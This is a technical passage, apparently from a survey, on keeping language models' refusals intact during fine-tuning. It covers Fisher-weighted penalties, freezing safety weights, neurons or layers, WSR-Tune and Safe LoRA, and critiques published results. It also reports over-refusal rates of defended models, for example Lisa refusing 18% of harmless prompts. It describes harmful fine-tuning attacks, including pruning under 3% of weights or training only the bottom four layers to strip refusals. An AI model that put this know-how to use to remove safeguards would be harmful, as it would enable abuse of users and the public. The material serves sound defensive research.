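The minimum is at a = 1/101 ≈ 0.01 and b = 1/1.01 ≈ 0.99. The sensitive weight, a, hardly moves, while b moves almost as far as the task requires. The safety penalty, ½(100a² + 0.01b²), is about 0.0098.

A uniform penalty applies the same coefficient to both weights, so here they move by equal amounts. Each can move only 0.014 if the increase in safety loss is to stay at 0.0098. The task loss, which starts at 1, then falls by less than 3%, compared with about 50% under EWC.

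EWC does better here because half of the task can be learned through a weight that refusals don't depend on. If the task needed only the first weight, EWC would prevent almost all of the learning.

The penalty discourages large weight changes but does not prevent them. Suppose a customer adds harmful examples that make the task loss 100 times as steep in the first weight. That weight then moves by 0.5 instead of 0.01, and the damage to safety rises to about 12.5, more than a thousand times its previous value. A larger μ would reduce the damage, but it would also restrict honest customers' fine-tuning.

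### Making the matrix computable

The Fisher matrix of a model with 7 billion weights has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. EWC keeps only the diagonal, which takes up as much space as the weights themselves, but this discards every interaction between weights. Suppose two weights affect refusals only through their sum, and all four of their entries in F are 50. With the full matrix, the penalty is 100 for raising both weights by 1, and zero for raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1. With only the diagonal, the penalty is 50 in both cases.

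The error can be much larger with more weights. If a thousand weights all affect refusals the same way and move together, the diagonal gives a penalty a thousand times too small.

Block-wise methods keep the interactions within each weight matrix and drop those between matrices. Even one block is usually too large to store, so Springer and colleagues projected each block's gradients onto 4,096 random directions. They used 100 safe answers from BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful and harmless responses, and found that a few directions had much higher curvature than the rest. Some of that pattern comes from the method, because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 directions with any curvature. The steep decline in curvature among the leading directions is better evidence that a few directions dominate.

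Researchers also simplify the average over responses. The Fisher is defined over every answer the model might give, but the empirical Fisher uses only the answer in the dataset. This saves computation but can be badly wrong when the model is confident. In the one-weight example, the dataset's answer is a refusal, so the empirical value is 0.01² = 0.0001, about a hundredth of the true value. If the model refused only 90% of the time, the empirical value would be a ninth of the true one. The empirical Fisher therefore underestimates by the largest factor on the prompts the model is most likely to refuse. Sampling answers from the model removes this bias, but if the model complies once in a hundred times, a stable estimate needs hundreds of samples.

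A still cruder version combines the gradients of a whole batch before squaring them. Gradients of 3 and −3 from two examples then cancel, so the weight looks unimportant. Van de Ven found this version in two popular software libraries and suspects it is the most widely used.

He compared the options on small image classifiers that learned five two-way classification tasks in turn, with 30 runs per option. On the harder benchmark, final accuracy was 84.9% with the exact diagonal, 83.3% with the empirical one and 69.5% with no penalty. Computing the exact diagonal on only 500 examples gave 84.6% and took less time than computing the empirical one on all the data. On the easier benchmark, the best accuracies were nearly identical, but the batched version needed a penalty strength μ orders of magnitude larger than the exact version did. A μ copied from another paper can therefore be useless if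 the two teams computed F differently.

These networks chose between two classes at a time, not among tens of thousands of tokens at every step as a language model does. The exact calculation is much harder for a language model, and the gap between methods may be larger.

### Uniform penalties and penalties on outputs

A uniform, or proximal, penalty replaces every Fisher value with the same number. Like a constraint that keeps the weights within a ball around the aligned weights, it needs no safety data and treats sharp and flat directions alike.

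*Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) alternates between steps on safety data and steps on the customer's data. In each phase it penalizes moving the weights by adding (ρ/2)‖w − w′‖² to the loss, where w is the current weights, w′ is the weights at the last switch and ρ is the strength of the penalty. Because the reference point moves at every switch, the penalty limits how far the model can drift within a phase but not how far it can end up from the original aligned weights, so the steps on safety data have to correct the drift that builds up across phases.

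The team introduced the penalty because alternation alone worked poorly when safety steps were scarce. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on film-review sentiment data in which 10% of the examples were harmful. With no safety steps, 51.6% of the model's answers to harmful prompts were unsafe. Equal numbers of safety and task steps reduced this to 46.0%, but with only one safety step in ten it was 48.4%. Adding the penalty lowered the rate by up to 6.5 percentage points compared with alternation alone, and reduced task accuracy by at most 0.43 points. The team also proves that training converges if ρ is large enough, but this doesn't guarantee that the resulting model is safe.

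A KL penalty on outputs avoids the Fisher approximation. At each step, the developer runs the aligned model and the model being fine-tuned on a set of prompts and adds a multiple of their KL divergence to the loss. The weights can move any distance in any direction, provided the outputs on those prompts stay similar. Near the aligned weights, this penalty is close to one that uses the full Fisher matrix. Further away, the KL penalty still measures the actual change in outputs on those prompts, while the Fisher approximation may be inaccurate.

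This accuracy takes more computation, because the aligned model, or at least its stored outputs, must be available throughout training. A Fisher diagonal can be computed once and reused for every customer without using the safety data again. Some methods limit the KL penalty to part of the output. Constrain-SFT, which Huang and colleagues describe, puts most of the constraint on the first few tokens of a response, where a refusal usually begins.

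### EWC compared with other ways to prevent forgetting

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of EWC on refusals in *Unforgotten Safety*. They safety-trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on 5,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless prompts, many of which resembled harmful ones. They then fine-tuned it with rank-8 LoRA on school mathematics, film-review sentiment or Python programming. They averaged the ASR over three sets of harmful prompts, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge.

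Besides EWC, they tested five methods from research on forgetting:

- Learning without Forgetting (LwF) penalises changes in the model's final internal activations on the customer's own data.
- Dark Experience Replay (DER) stores safety prompts with the aligned model's raw output scores and penalises any departure from those scores.
- A-GEM removes the part of each update that would raise the loss on stored safety examples.
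- Refresh Learning trains on stored safety examples and adds a step that deliberately unlearns unimportant information.
- MagMax merges models after training. For each weight, it keeps the largest change from the base model.

The table shows the results for benign data. Each cell gives the ASR, then task performance, both in percent.

| Method | Mathematics | Sentiment | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
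| EWC | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| LwF | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| DER | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2 / 22.0 | 0.2 / 87.3 | 0.0 / 20.1 |
| MagMax | 16.0 / 22.8 | 2.2 / 90.4 | 9.3 / 14.6 |

EWC's penalty looks too weak for mathematics and too strong for code. On mathematics, the model learned the task almost as well as with ordinary fine-tuning, but it still complied with 44.8% of harmful prompts. On code, the attack success rate fell to 8.7%, but the model lost more than half of its programming score.

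EWC might have done better with better tuning. The paper's description of its training settings omits the penalty strength and how the team computed F, both of which mattered in van de Ven's experiments. The results are therefore stronger evidence against EWC as the team ran it than against a carefully computed Fisher penalty.

DER, A-GEM and Refresh Learning also had an advantage unrelated to geometry, because they used safety examples throughout fine-tuning. LwF is a fairer comparison with EWC because neither used safety examples at this stage. LwF holds the model's internal outputs in place instead of its weights, and it protected refusals far better. On mathematics, its ASR was 2.7% against EWC's 44.8%, though its task performance was 3.4 points lower.

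Alssum and colleagues dropped EWC before their tests on poisoned data, so their work doesn't show how well EWC works when the data contains harmful examples. When 10% of the mathematics data was harmful, the attack success rate was 76.7% for ordinary fine-tuning, 16.6% for A-GEM, 2.7% for LwF, 2.3% for DER and 1.8% for Lisa. At 30%, the rate was still only 4.8% for DER and 7.1% for Lisa, but it rose to 59.9% for LwF.

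LwF's ASR on all three tasks is identical to the decimal place in the benign and 10% poisoned results, which suggests that the team may have copied one set of numbers into the other table.

Models with low ASRs also refused more harmless requests. After the poisoned mathematics run, the model trained with Lisa refused 18.0% of harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones, compared with 14.4% for DER, 3.0% for LwF and 1.3% for ordinary fine-tuning.

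### Splitting the update by Fisher direction

AlignGuard-LoRA tries to avoid EWC's conflict between safety and learning by splitting the update into two parts and treating them differently. Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, compute a Fisher matrix for each layer and keep enough of its highest-curvature directions to account for 80% of the total curvature. They project the LoRA update onto these directions to get ΔW_A, which they call alignment-critical. The remainder, ΔW_T, is for learning the task.

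The training loss has four parts:

- the ordinary task loss
- a Fisher-weighted penalty on ΔW_A
- a separate and usually milder penalty on ΔW_T, to keep training stable
- a penalty on overlap between ΔW_A and ΔW_T.

The team built a test called DriftCheck from 5,000 harmless and 5,000 harmful one-line prompts. In the reported results, Llama 3 refused 91.3% of the harmful prompts before fine-tuning on a summarisation task, 71.4% after fine-tuning with ordinary LoRA and 92.3% after fine-tuning with AlignGuard-LoRA. Scores on general language tasks changed little.

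It is much less clear why the method works. The team computes the Fisher matrix from the loss on samples of the new task's data, not on safety prompts, so its high-curvature directions are those that matter most to the task. To connect them to safety, the team made artificial updates along individual directions and found that those with higher curvature reduced refusals more. This is useful evidence of some overlap between the directions that matter to the task and those that matter to safety. But a direction that strongly changes the model's outputs on task data may well change its outputs on everything, and a direction that affects only refusals would not show up in this matrix.

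One term in the overlap penalty, the squared cosine of the angle between ΔW_A and ΔW_T, has no effect as defined. Projection makes ΔW_A and ΔW_T perpendicular, as 3M₁ and M₂ are in the 2×2 example, so the cosine is always zero. The paper reports that removing this term increased the loss of refusals by 11.4%, but something else must have caused that difference, such as random variation between runs or an implementation that departs from the formula.

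The other ablations, which each removed one component, are also hard to interpret. Refusals got worse by about 17% without the Fisher penalty, 14.8% without the whole overlap penalty and 22% without the split, but another passage gives a range of 8–15%. The paper reports a 50% reduction in lost refusals overall, but its figures show that ordinary LoRA lost 19.9 percentage points and AlignGuard-LoRA lost none, which would be a 100% reduction. Until someone reproduces the results, they are weak evidence that Fisher weighting is what protects the refusals.

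### A penalty on activations in guard models

In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) apply a related penalty to guard models, which screen the messages sent to another model. Developers sometimes fine-tune a guard for a particular field, which can damage it as it does a chat model. The team fine-tuned three guards on 2,000 Alpaca examples with and without the penalty.

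The method penalizes changes in activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers, instead of changes in weights. Before fine-tuning, the team runs harmful and harmless prompts through the guard and finds the 32 directions per layer that best capture the difference between them. During fine-tuning, the penalty applies to any change in the activations along those directions, and it is larger for some directions than for others.

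The paper calls these weightings Fisher information, but each is actually the average squared size of the activations along a direction, calculated without gradients. A direction can have large activations without affecting the verdict, or small activations and a decisive effect. Unlike activation size, the gradient-based Fisher would distinguish these cases.

Developers can use EWC with LoRA even though LoRA freezes the original weights. LoRA's change to each matrix is the product BA, so a developer can compute it at any step and penalise it, as AlignGuard-LoRA does. Hossain and colleagues chose activations partly because they consider EWC incompatible with LoRA.

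The most striking result came from Granite Guardian, an IBM guard model, whose refusal rate fell from 85% to 0% after ordinary fine-tuning but only to 75% with the penalty. The test used 20 prompts, so these rates represent 17, 0 and 15 refusals, counted by keyword detection. This method works poorly for guard models because many of them reply with a verdict such as "unsafe" instead of a refusal phrase. That probably explains why Llama Guard 3 scored only 5% before fine-tuning.

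A larger test of another guard, WildGuard, used four sets of harmful prompts and a judge model. The ASR was 9.2% before fine-tuning, 17.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.6% after fine-tuning with the penalty. This is better evidence that the method has an effect, but it doesn't show that the Fisher weighting matters. The team lists ablations of each component among the paper's contributions but reports none, so a penalty that treats all parameters equally might have worked just as well. The results also don't show how well the guards learned from the new data.

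The paper's other refinement, adapting the penalty strength during training, could have had only a small effect. The strength rises when the task and the penalty pull the weights in opposite directions, but by at most 2.5% every 20 steps. Three passes over 2,000 examples, with 32 examples per step, take about 190 steps, so the strength could have risen by at most a quarter.

### Where the Fisher approximation breaks

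The formula ½ΔθᵀFΔθ is accurate for small displacements, but the displacement that stops a model from refusing can be much larger. In the one-weight example, moving w from 4.6 to 0 lowers the probability of refusal from 99% to 50%. The true KL divergence is 0.64, but the formula gives 0.10. The Fisher value is low at the start because a confident model's outputs barely change with a small step, and it rises as the model becomes less sure. A penalty that uses the starting value is therefore too small for the part of the move that does the most harm. In a full-sized model, the directions in which the outputs are most sensitive can also change along the way.

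Springer and colleagues tested how well the formula tracks actual damage to safety. They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, on seven datasets ranging from dialogue summaries to explicitly harmful examples. For each fine-tuned model they computed an overlap score, ΔθᵀFΔθ, using the block-wise, randomly projected version of F. A judge rated the harmfulness of the models' answers to AdvBench prompts from 1 to 5.

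When they trained all the weights, the overlap score separated most of the harmful datasets from the benign ones. An important exception was a set of 100 Alpaca examples chosen because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. Training on these examples raised Llama's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70, but the set's overlap score was not clearly higher than those of the benign datasets. The team suggests that noise from the random projection or the variety of the Alpaca examples may be the cause.

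With LoRA, the overlap score had no clear relation to harmfulness. The team attributes this to LoRA introducing new dominant directions into the weight matrices, which makes a Fisher matrix computed beforehand less reliable. EWC in *Unforgotten Safety* and AlignGuard-LoRA both applied their penalties to LoRA updates. If the Fisher penalty on a LoRA update is a poor indicator of how harmful the model has become, keeping that penalty low may not keep the model safe. EWC's diagonal approximation is even cruder, since it omits the interactions within each matrix that the overlap score includes.

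Even an exact Fisher matrix depends on the prompts used to compute it. Because F is an average, a direction with a curvature of 100 on one prompt in a thousand and zero on the others gets a value of only 0.1. If no prompt in the set elicits a behaviour, the penalty leaves the weights that behaviour depends on free to move. Hossain and colleagues had only 38 different harmful prompts, and they blame thin coverage for the one category in which their method made WildGuard worse. In that category, physical harm, the ASR rose from 0% to 10%. These rates appear to come from ten prompts, so the rise is probably due to a single answer, which is too little to confirm their explanation. A KL penalty has the same weakness because it also measures changes only on the prompts the developer supplies.

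## Freezing the weights that matter for safety

Freezing prevents changes to the weights that refusals depend on, whereas a Fisher-weighted penalty only discourages them. The developer holds the most important weights at their aligned values and trains the others, which amounts to an infinite penalty on the frozen weights and none on the rest. How well the method works depends on which weights the developer chooses to freeze.

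### Scoring weights by the effect of removing them

An early attempt to find these weights came from Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They worked with the 7- and 13-billion-weight chat versions of Llama-2 and scored every weight twice, once on refusals of harmful AdvBench prompts and once on ordinary Alpaca answers. Their main score for a weight w was

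average of |w × (gradient of the loss with respect to w)|,

which estimates how much the loss would change if w were zero. They called a weight safety-critical if it ranked near the top for refusals but not for ordinary answers. The second condition was necessary because many weights serve both purposes. When the team removed the top weights for refusals without it, the 7-billion-weight model's accuracy on six general tests fell from 58% to about 35%.

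With both conditions, removing less than 3% of the weights pushed the ASR close to 100%, while accuracy stayed above 50%. Removing ranks had a similar effect. The team used SVD to find the output directions that each weight matrix uses most when the model refuses, and kept only the part perpendicular to the directions it uses most for ordinary answers. Removing fewer than 100 of 4,096 such directions, about 2.5%, also broke the refusals. In one case, the ASR on plain requests rose to 71% while accuracy stayed at 58%.

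If so few weights carry the refusals, freezing them might preserve the refusals during fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-chat on Alpaca examples while freezing a growing share of the weights, starting with those that scored highest for safety. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR).

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
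| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing two thirds of the model more than halved the attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning on ten examples, but made little difference after a hundred. The ASR in the top row of the table is surprisingly high for harmless data. Qi and colleagues measured only 16.1% for the same model after training on Alpaca. Wei and colleagues counted refusals by keyword, which probably explains some of the gap, but their test may still be harsher than most benign fine-tuning.

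### Why removal and freezing can disagree

A removal test changes one set of weights and leaves the others alone, while fine-tuning with that set frozen does the opposite. Suppose a model refuses whenever *a* + *b* is greater than 1, and that *a* = 5 and *b* = 0. Setting *a* to zero ends the refusals and setting *b* to zero does nothing, so a removal test identifies only *a* as important. But if the developer freezes *a* at 5, training can still end the refusals by moving *b* to −5.

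The score that Wei and colleagues used has this problem. The two weights have the same gradient, because a small change to either has the same effect on the sum. The score multiplies the gradient by the weight, and b is zero, so b scores zero and stays trainable even though changing it can end the refusals just as easily.

Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning easily creates new pathways around the frozen weights because the original pathways are so sparse. A related, geometric reason is that a direction that damages refusals may involve small changes to many weights. If the direction is spread evenly over all the weights, freezing 67% of them still leaves a third of its squared length in trainable weights. A displacement confined to those weights has to be only about 1.75 times as long to move the model equally far in the harmful direction.

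### Safety neurons

*Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a neuron as a whole row or column of a weight matrix, and calls it a safety neuron if zeroing it changes the model's internal activations by more than a set threshold on every harmful prompt in a collection. Removing safety neurons that made up about 0.5% of all neurons in Llama-2-7B-Chat raised the average attack success rate from 4.2% to 87.2%, compared with 6.0% when the same number of neurons were removed at random.

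In that model, 77% of the safety neurons were in the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. Wei and colleagues' results pointed more towards the feed-forward layers, where the weights important for safety overlapped least with those important for ordinary answers. Both groups of weights pass a removal test, so passing the test doesn't show that a group is the only place where refusals can be broken.

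Zhao and colleagues propose two methods that give a model extra safety training before it learns a new task. SN-Tune trains the safety neurons on 50 examples of refusals and freezes everything else. RSN-Tune also freezes any safety neuron that is important for processing ordinary Wikipedia text. Neither method freezes the safety neurons while the model learns the new task. The idea behind RSN-Tune is that this later fine-tuning will mostly change the general-purpose neurons, so refusals strengthened in other neurons should survive.

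The team then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | ASR before any of this training | Ordinary fine-tuning | After SN-Tune | After RSN-Tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 41% | 38% | 26% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 36% | 79% | 72% | 41% |

RSN-Tune made Llama-2 considerably safer with almost no loss in mathematical ability, but the model still answered a quarter of the harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the model having too few safety neurons that don't also serve general functions. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) likewise reports a large overlap between the neurons for safety and those for helpfulness.

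Kim and colleagues, whose own method comes later in this section, describe SN-Tune as freezing the safety neurons while the model trains on the new task. The poor results they report for SN-Tune may therefore come from a different procedure than the published one.

### Safety layers

A developer can also freeze whole layers. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, identified a small group of consecutive middle layers that are crucial for distinguishing malicious requests from normal ones. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, these are layers 6 to 14 of 32. Their method, SPPFT, freezes those layers during fine-tuning. It largely preserved refusals in tests with ordinary instructions and backdoor data, which teaches a model to respond to a hidden trigger.

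Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested freezing against harmful fine-tuning. They froze the published layers in four models and trained all the others on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. The models refused more than 92% of harmful prompts before this training and between 0% and 19% after it. Freezing the same number of layers elsewhere worked about as well.

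To rule out a bad choice of layers, the team also located the important layers in a different way. They ran the original model alongside a damaged copy and, throughout the answer, replaced the copy's activations at one layer with the original's. In Llama-3.1-8B, doing this at layer 12 had almost no effect, but at layer 15 it restored most refusals. This suggested that the damage lay in layer 15 and below. When they froze layers 0 to 17 and repeated the attack, the model again refused at most 1% of harmful prompts.

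When they repeated the overwriting on this second damaged model, refusals came back only at layer 27 or 28, because training had broken them in the upper layers, the only ones it could still change. When the freeze covered only layers 0 to 5, the point of recovery stayed at layer 15. This kind of training therefore did its damage at the original location when the layers there were trainable, but was almost as effective in other layers when they were frozen. A freeze confined to the middle of a network also leaves the bottom four layers trainable, and an attack that trained only those four cut refusals to 32% or less in all six models the team tested.

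Counting only refusals understates the effect of freezing. Across the six models, the share of answers that had no refusal phrase but were rated safe by Llama Guard 3 rose from 7% to 30%. Many of these answers repeated the request, then said it was illegal or unethical. Even with freezing, the models were still far less safe than the originals.

Freezing worked much better against a handful of harmful examples. After fine-tuning on five, Llama-3.1-8B refused at most 5% of harmful prompts with no layers frozen and 91–96% with layers 0 to 17 frozen. Freezing 18 layers at the other end of the network gave only 16–24%, so the protection depended on which layers were frozen, not just how many. By 25 examples, the protection had collapsed. When harmful examples made up 5% of a mixed training set, the model with frozen layers still refused 74–92% of harmful prompts and learned its task, but at 15%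 it refused only 8–14%. Lee and colleagues conclude that freezing can protect a customer whose data accidentally contain a few harmful examples, but can't protect a provider from a customer who chooses how many to include.

### WSR-Tune: changing coordinates before freezing

All these methods freeze weights, rows or layers as they happen to be laid out in the model. WSR-Tune, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, first rewrites each weight matrix in new coordinates, chosen so that fewer numbers carry the safety behaviour. It has five steps:

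1. Run the aligned model on harmful prompts paired with refusals, and record the activations h that enter each weight matrix W, one vector per token.
2. Add up the matrices hhᵀ over all tokens and find the eigenvectors of the total. These are perpendicular directions u₁, u₂ and so on, ordered by how much of the activations' squared length lies along each. They form the columns of a matrix U.
3. Replace W with W̃ = WU. The model behaves exactly as before, because W̃Uᵀ = W.
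4. Score each coefficient of W̃ by the size of its gradient on the safety examples, |∂L/∂W̃ᵢⱼ|, summed over the examples.
5. Freeze the highest-scoring coefficients in each matrix, 10% by default, and train the rest on the new task.

Freezing the coefficient in row i and column j fixes how strongly output i responds to an input along uⱼ. Fine-tuning can still change how the outputs respond to other inputs. The score in step 4 doesn't multiply by the weight, unlike the one Wei and colleagues used, so a coefficient near zero can still rank highly.

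A 2×2 matrix shows what the rotation does. Let W have rows (4, 2) and (1, 3), and suppose every activation on the safety prompts is a multiple of (1, 1). The matrix maps (1, 1) to (6, 4), the output to protect. The two entries in each row affect this output equally, so the gradients in the two columns are equal. If the developer freezes the first column, training can still change the second to (−4, −1), which makes the output (0, 0).

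The eigenvectors here are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. In these coordinates,

W̃ = the matrix with rows (4.24, 1.41) and (2.83, −1.41).

An input of (1, 1) now uses only the first column, because it has no component along the second eigenvector. The gradient on the safety prompts is therefore zero in the second column. Freezing the first column keeps the output at (6, 4) however the second column changes. The earlier freeze also fixed two of the four numbers, but it did not protect the output. With the first column frozen, the second can still learn new responses to inputs along (1, −1).

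Real activations spread over many directions, and a mathematics problem will share many of them with a harmful request. Kim and colleagues measured how much of the activations' squared length fell along the frozen directions, using safety and mathematics examples that were not used to choose those directions. With 10% of coefficients frozen in the rotated coordinates, the share was 53.0% for safety and 35.9% for mathematics, compared with 32.1% and 28.7% in ordinary coordinates. The rotation makes the freeze more selective, but the mathematics task still uses much of what is frozen.

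Finding the new coordinates for Llama-2-7B-Chat took about ten minutes on one GPU, compared with 39 minutes for fine-tuning. A version for LoRA freezes entries in the two thin matrices instead. Because the change to the model is the product of those matrices, freezing an entry doesn't hold any particular response constant, so the protection is looser.

### How much the new coordinates add

Kim and colleagues first tested freezing on a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B model. They averaged the attack success rate (ASR) over plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak.

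| Coefficients frozen during fine-tuning | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 53.8% |
| 10%, ordinary coordinates | 34.0% |
| 30%, ordinary coordinates | 21.4% |
| 50%, ordinary coordinates | 18.4% |
| 10%, new coordinates | 14.7% |

Freezing a tenth of the coefficients in the new coordinates worked better than freezing half of them in the old coordinates, so the change of coordinates seems to matter a great deal for this model.

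The results look different in the ablation on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Meta's aligned version. The team fine-tuned it on GSM8K and tested the ordinary weights with the same kind of gradient-based mask. They also adapted the neuron and rank methods of Wei and colleagues into defences.

| Method | Average ASR | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20.8% | 41.2% |
| Neurons chosen as in Wei and colleagues | 15.8% | 40.3% |
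| Ranks chosen as in Wei and colleagues | 15.1% | 39.4% |
| Gradient mask, ordinary coordinates | 9.2% | 40.4% |
| Gradient mask, new coordinates (WSR-Tune) | 6.9% | 39.0% |

The mask alone lowers the attack success rate (ASR) by 11.6 percentage points. Changing the coordinates lowers it by another 2.3 points but also reduces accuracy by 1.4 points. The method for choosing what to freeze appears to matter more than the choice of coordinates, since the gradient mask does 6.6 points better than the neuron method in the same coordinates.

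These averages cover only jailbreaks. Even after ordinary fine-tuning, the model complied with none of the plain requests, whereas Zhao and colleagues found an ASR of 41% after training the same model on the same dataset. Differences in training settings or prompts could explain the gap, and they make it risky to compare the two papers' figures.

A gap of 2.3 points is also not much larger than the noise. Kim and colleagues trained with a single random seed, but one of their side experiments shows how much results vary. They reordered the rows of the rotated matrices and flipped some signs. This only relabels the coefficients, so the same ones should be frozen and training should follow the same path apart from rounding errors. Yet the average ASR was 8.4% instead of 6.9%. Another run, which used half as much safety data to score the coefficients, gave 9.1%, practically the same as the mask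 in ordinary coordinates.

It's also unclear whether freezing itself helps in the rotated coordinates. Freezing only 1% of the coefficients gave an ASR of 6.8%, as good as freezing 10%, while freezing 30% gave 8.1%. Freezing a very small set of coefficients may provide nearly all the benefit, or the rotation itself may change how the model learns. The optimizer, AdamW, adjusts the step size separately for each coefficient, so it takes a different path in rotated coordinates even with nothing frozen. A run with the rotation and no freezing would separate these explanations, but the smallest frozen fraction in the published tests is 1%.

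The 19-point gap between coordinates in the first test is much too large to be explained by noise of this size. The model in that test was also far more fragile, with an ASR of 53.8% after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 20.8% for the Chat model. The new coordinates may therefore help most when the original safety training is weak, although two models are too few to establish that. For a model like Llama-2-7B-Chat, a developer could get most of the benefit from the gradient mask without the rotation.

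These fine-tuning tasks were all harmless. A customer who supplies enough harmful examples may still be able to undo the protection, because WSR-Tune leaves 90% of the coefficients trainable. In the 2×2 example, the protection was perfect only because every harmful prompt produced an activation exactly along (1, 1). If one produced (1.2, 0.8) instead, training could cancel the first output by moving its free coefficient from 1.41 to about −21. With the ordinary freeze, moving the free weight from 2 to −6 would be enough, so the rotation makes the required change nearly three times as large.

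## Directions taken from the difference between base and aligned weights

Methods that freeze weights have to run the model on harmful prompts to find which weights to protect. Developers of open models often publish the base model alongside the aligned one, so researchers can compare the two sets of weights without using any prompts. Subtracting the base weights from the aligned weights gives the alignment vector, which contains all the changes made by instruction and safety training. If the model's safety comes from those changes, it should be possible to use the alignment vector to tell which later changes to the weights are safe.

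The alignment vector reflects much more than safety training. Part of it makes the model follow instructions, and subtracting the base weights from the aligned weights can't separate that part from the part that makes the model refuse.

### How Safe LoRA corrects an update

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, used the alignment vector to repair a model after LoRA fine-tuning. They treat each weight matrix separately, in four steps:

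1. Compute the alignment matrix V = W_aligned − W_base.
2. Build a projector from it, Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. Multiplying an update ΔW by Ĉ keeps the part whose outputs lie in directions that V can produce.
3. Compute the similarity between the update and its projection, which is the cosine ⟨ΔW, ĈΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖ ‖ĈΔW‖). The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.
4. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with ĈΔW. Otherwise leave the update alone.

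Suppose V is a single column, (1, 1). The projector is then M₁ from the earlier 2×2 example, the matrix whose entries are all ½. The update 3M₁ + M₂ projects to 3M₁, and the similarity between the update and its projection is 3/√10, or about 0.95. With τ = 0.35, Safe LoRA keeps this update unchanged. The update M₁ + 3M₂ projects to M₁ with a similarity of about 0.32, which is below τ, so Safe LoRA replaces it with M₁.

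The threshold exists because projecting every matrix would discard too much of what the model had learned. Hsu and colleagues suppose that most of the damage comes from the updates that differ most from the alignment matrix, so correcting those should be enough.

The experiments used Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on two attention matrices in each layer. Each cell below gives the ASR, measured by keyword detection, followed by task performance. Task performance is word overlap with reference summaries for the summarization dataset and the MT-Bench score out of 10 for the other two datasets.

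| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary LoRA | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 95.8% / 4.54 | 3.0% / 6.34 |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 45.5% / 50.7% | 8.8% / 49.8% |
| Dialogue summaries only | 9.7% / 49.6% | 3.9% / 51.0% |
| Alpaca | 86.7% / 5.06 | 6.7% / 5.62 |

The Alpaca figure for ordinary LoRA probably overstates the harm, since GPT-4 gave the same model an average harmfulness score of only 2.25 out of 5. The summarisation result is the most useful for a developer. Safe LoRA projected seven of the 64 updates, about 11%, and removed most of the damage with almost no loss in task performance. Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed about 35% of its updates projected, and its ASR on the mixed data fell only from 20.6% to 10.3%.

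### What the projection does to an update

The formula for Ĉ breaks down for the matrices in this experiment. The attention matrices of Llama-2-7B are square, with 4,096 rows and columns. If V is square and has an inverse, then

V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ = V V⁻¹ (Vᵀ)⁻¹ Vᵀ = I.

Multiplying by the identity matrix I changes nothing, so every update would have a similarity of 1 and Safe LoRA would correct none of them. Yet Hsu and colleagues report that this version kept harmfulness to 1.18 out of 5 after training on purely harmful data. Their calculation must have differed from the exact formula, perhaps because of rounding errors in the inverse.

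They also propose a faster matrix, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, which takes about 0.009 seconds to build instead of 2.2 and gave slightly better results. Unlike a projector, C multiplies the part of an update along each of V's output directions by σ²/‖V‖, where σ is V's singular value for that direction, so a small V shrinks the update. For example, the multiplier is 1.41 when V is (1, 1) but 0.014 when V is (0.01, 0.01), which points the same way.

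Real alignment vectors are short in this sense. The average multiplier over a matrix's n output directions is ‖V‖/n. Chen and colleagues measured safety basins in Qwen2.5-7B and found that its whole alignment vector had a length of about 26. The model's main attention matrices have 3,584 output directions, so the average multiplier for any one of them is at most about 0.7%. Llama-2's alignment vector may be longer, but it would have to be more than a hundred times longer to bring the average near 1.

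The fast version therefore probably erases most of any update it projects. The results on purely harmful data, where the team projected every update, fit this explanation. The repaired model had the same ASR as the original, 3.03%, and almost the same MT-Bench score, 6.34 against 6.31. Deleting the updates would have restored the original model exactly. The team also tried building V from a copy of the model fine-tuned on harmful data instead of from the base model, and the results were nearly the same. This is easier to explain if the method mostly shrinks the update than if the particular directions in V matter a great deal.

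Safe LoRA may still be good at choosing which updates to remove, because on the summarisation data it found seven whose removal hardly affected task performance. Two controls, setting those seven updates to zero and setting seven chosen at random to zero, would show how much the alignment vector contributes.

### The AsFT penalty

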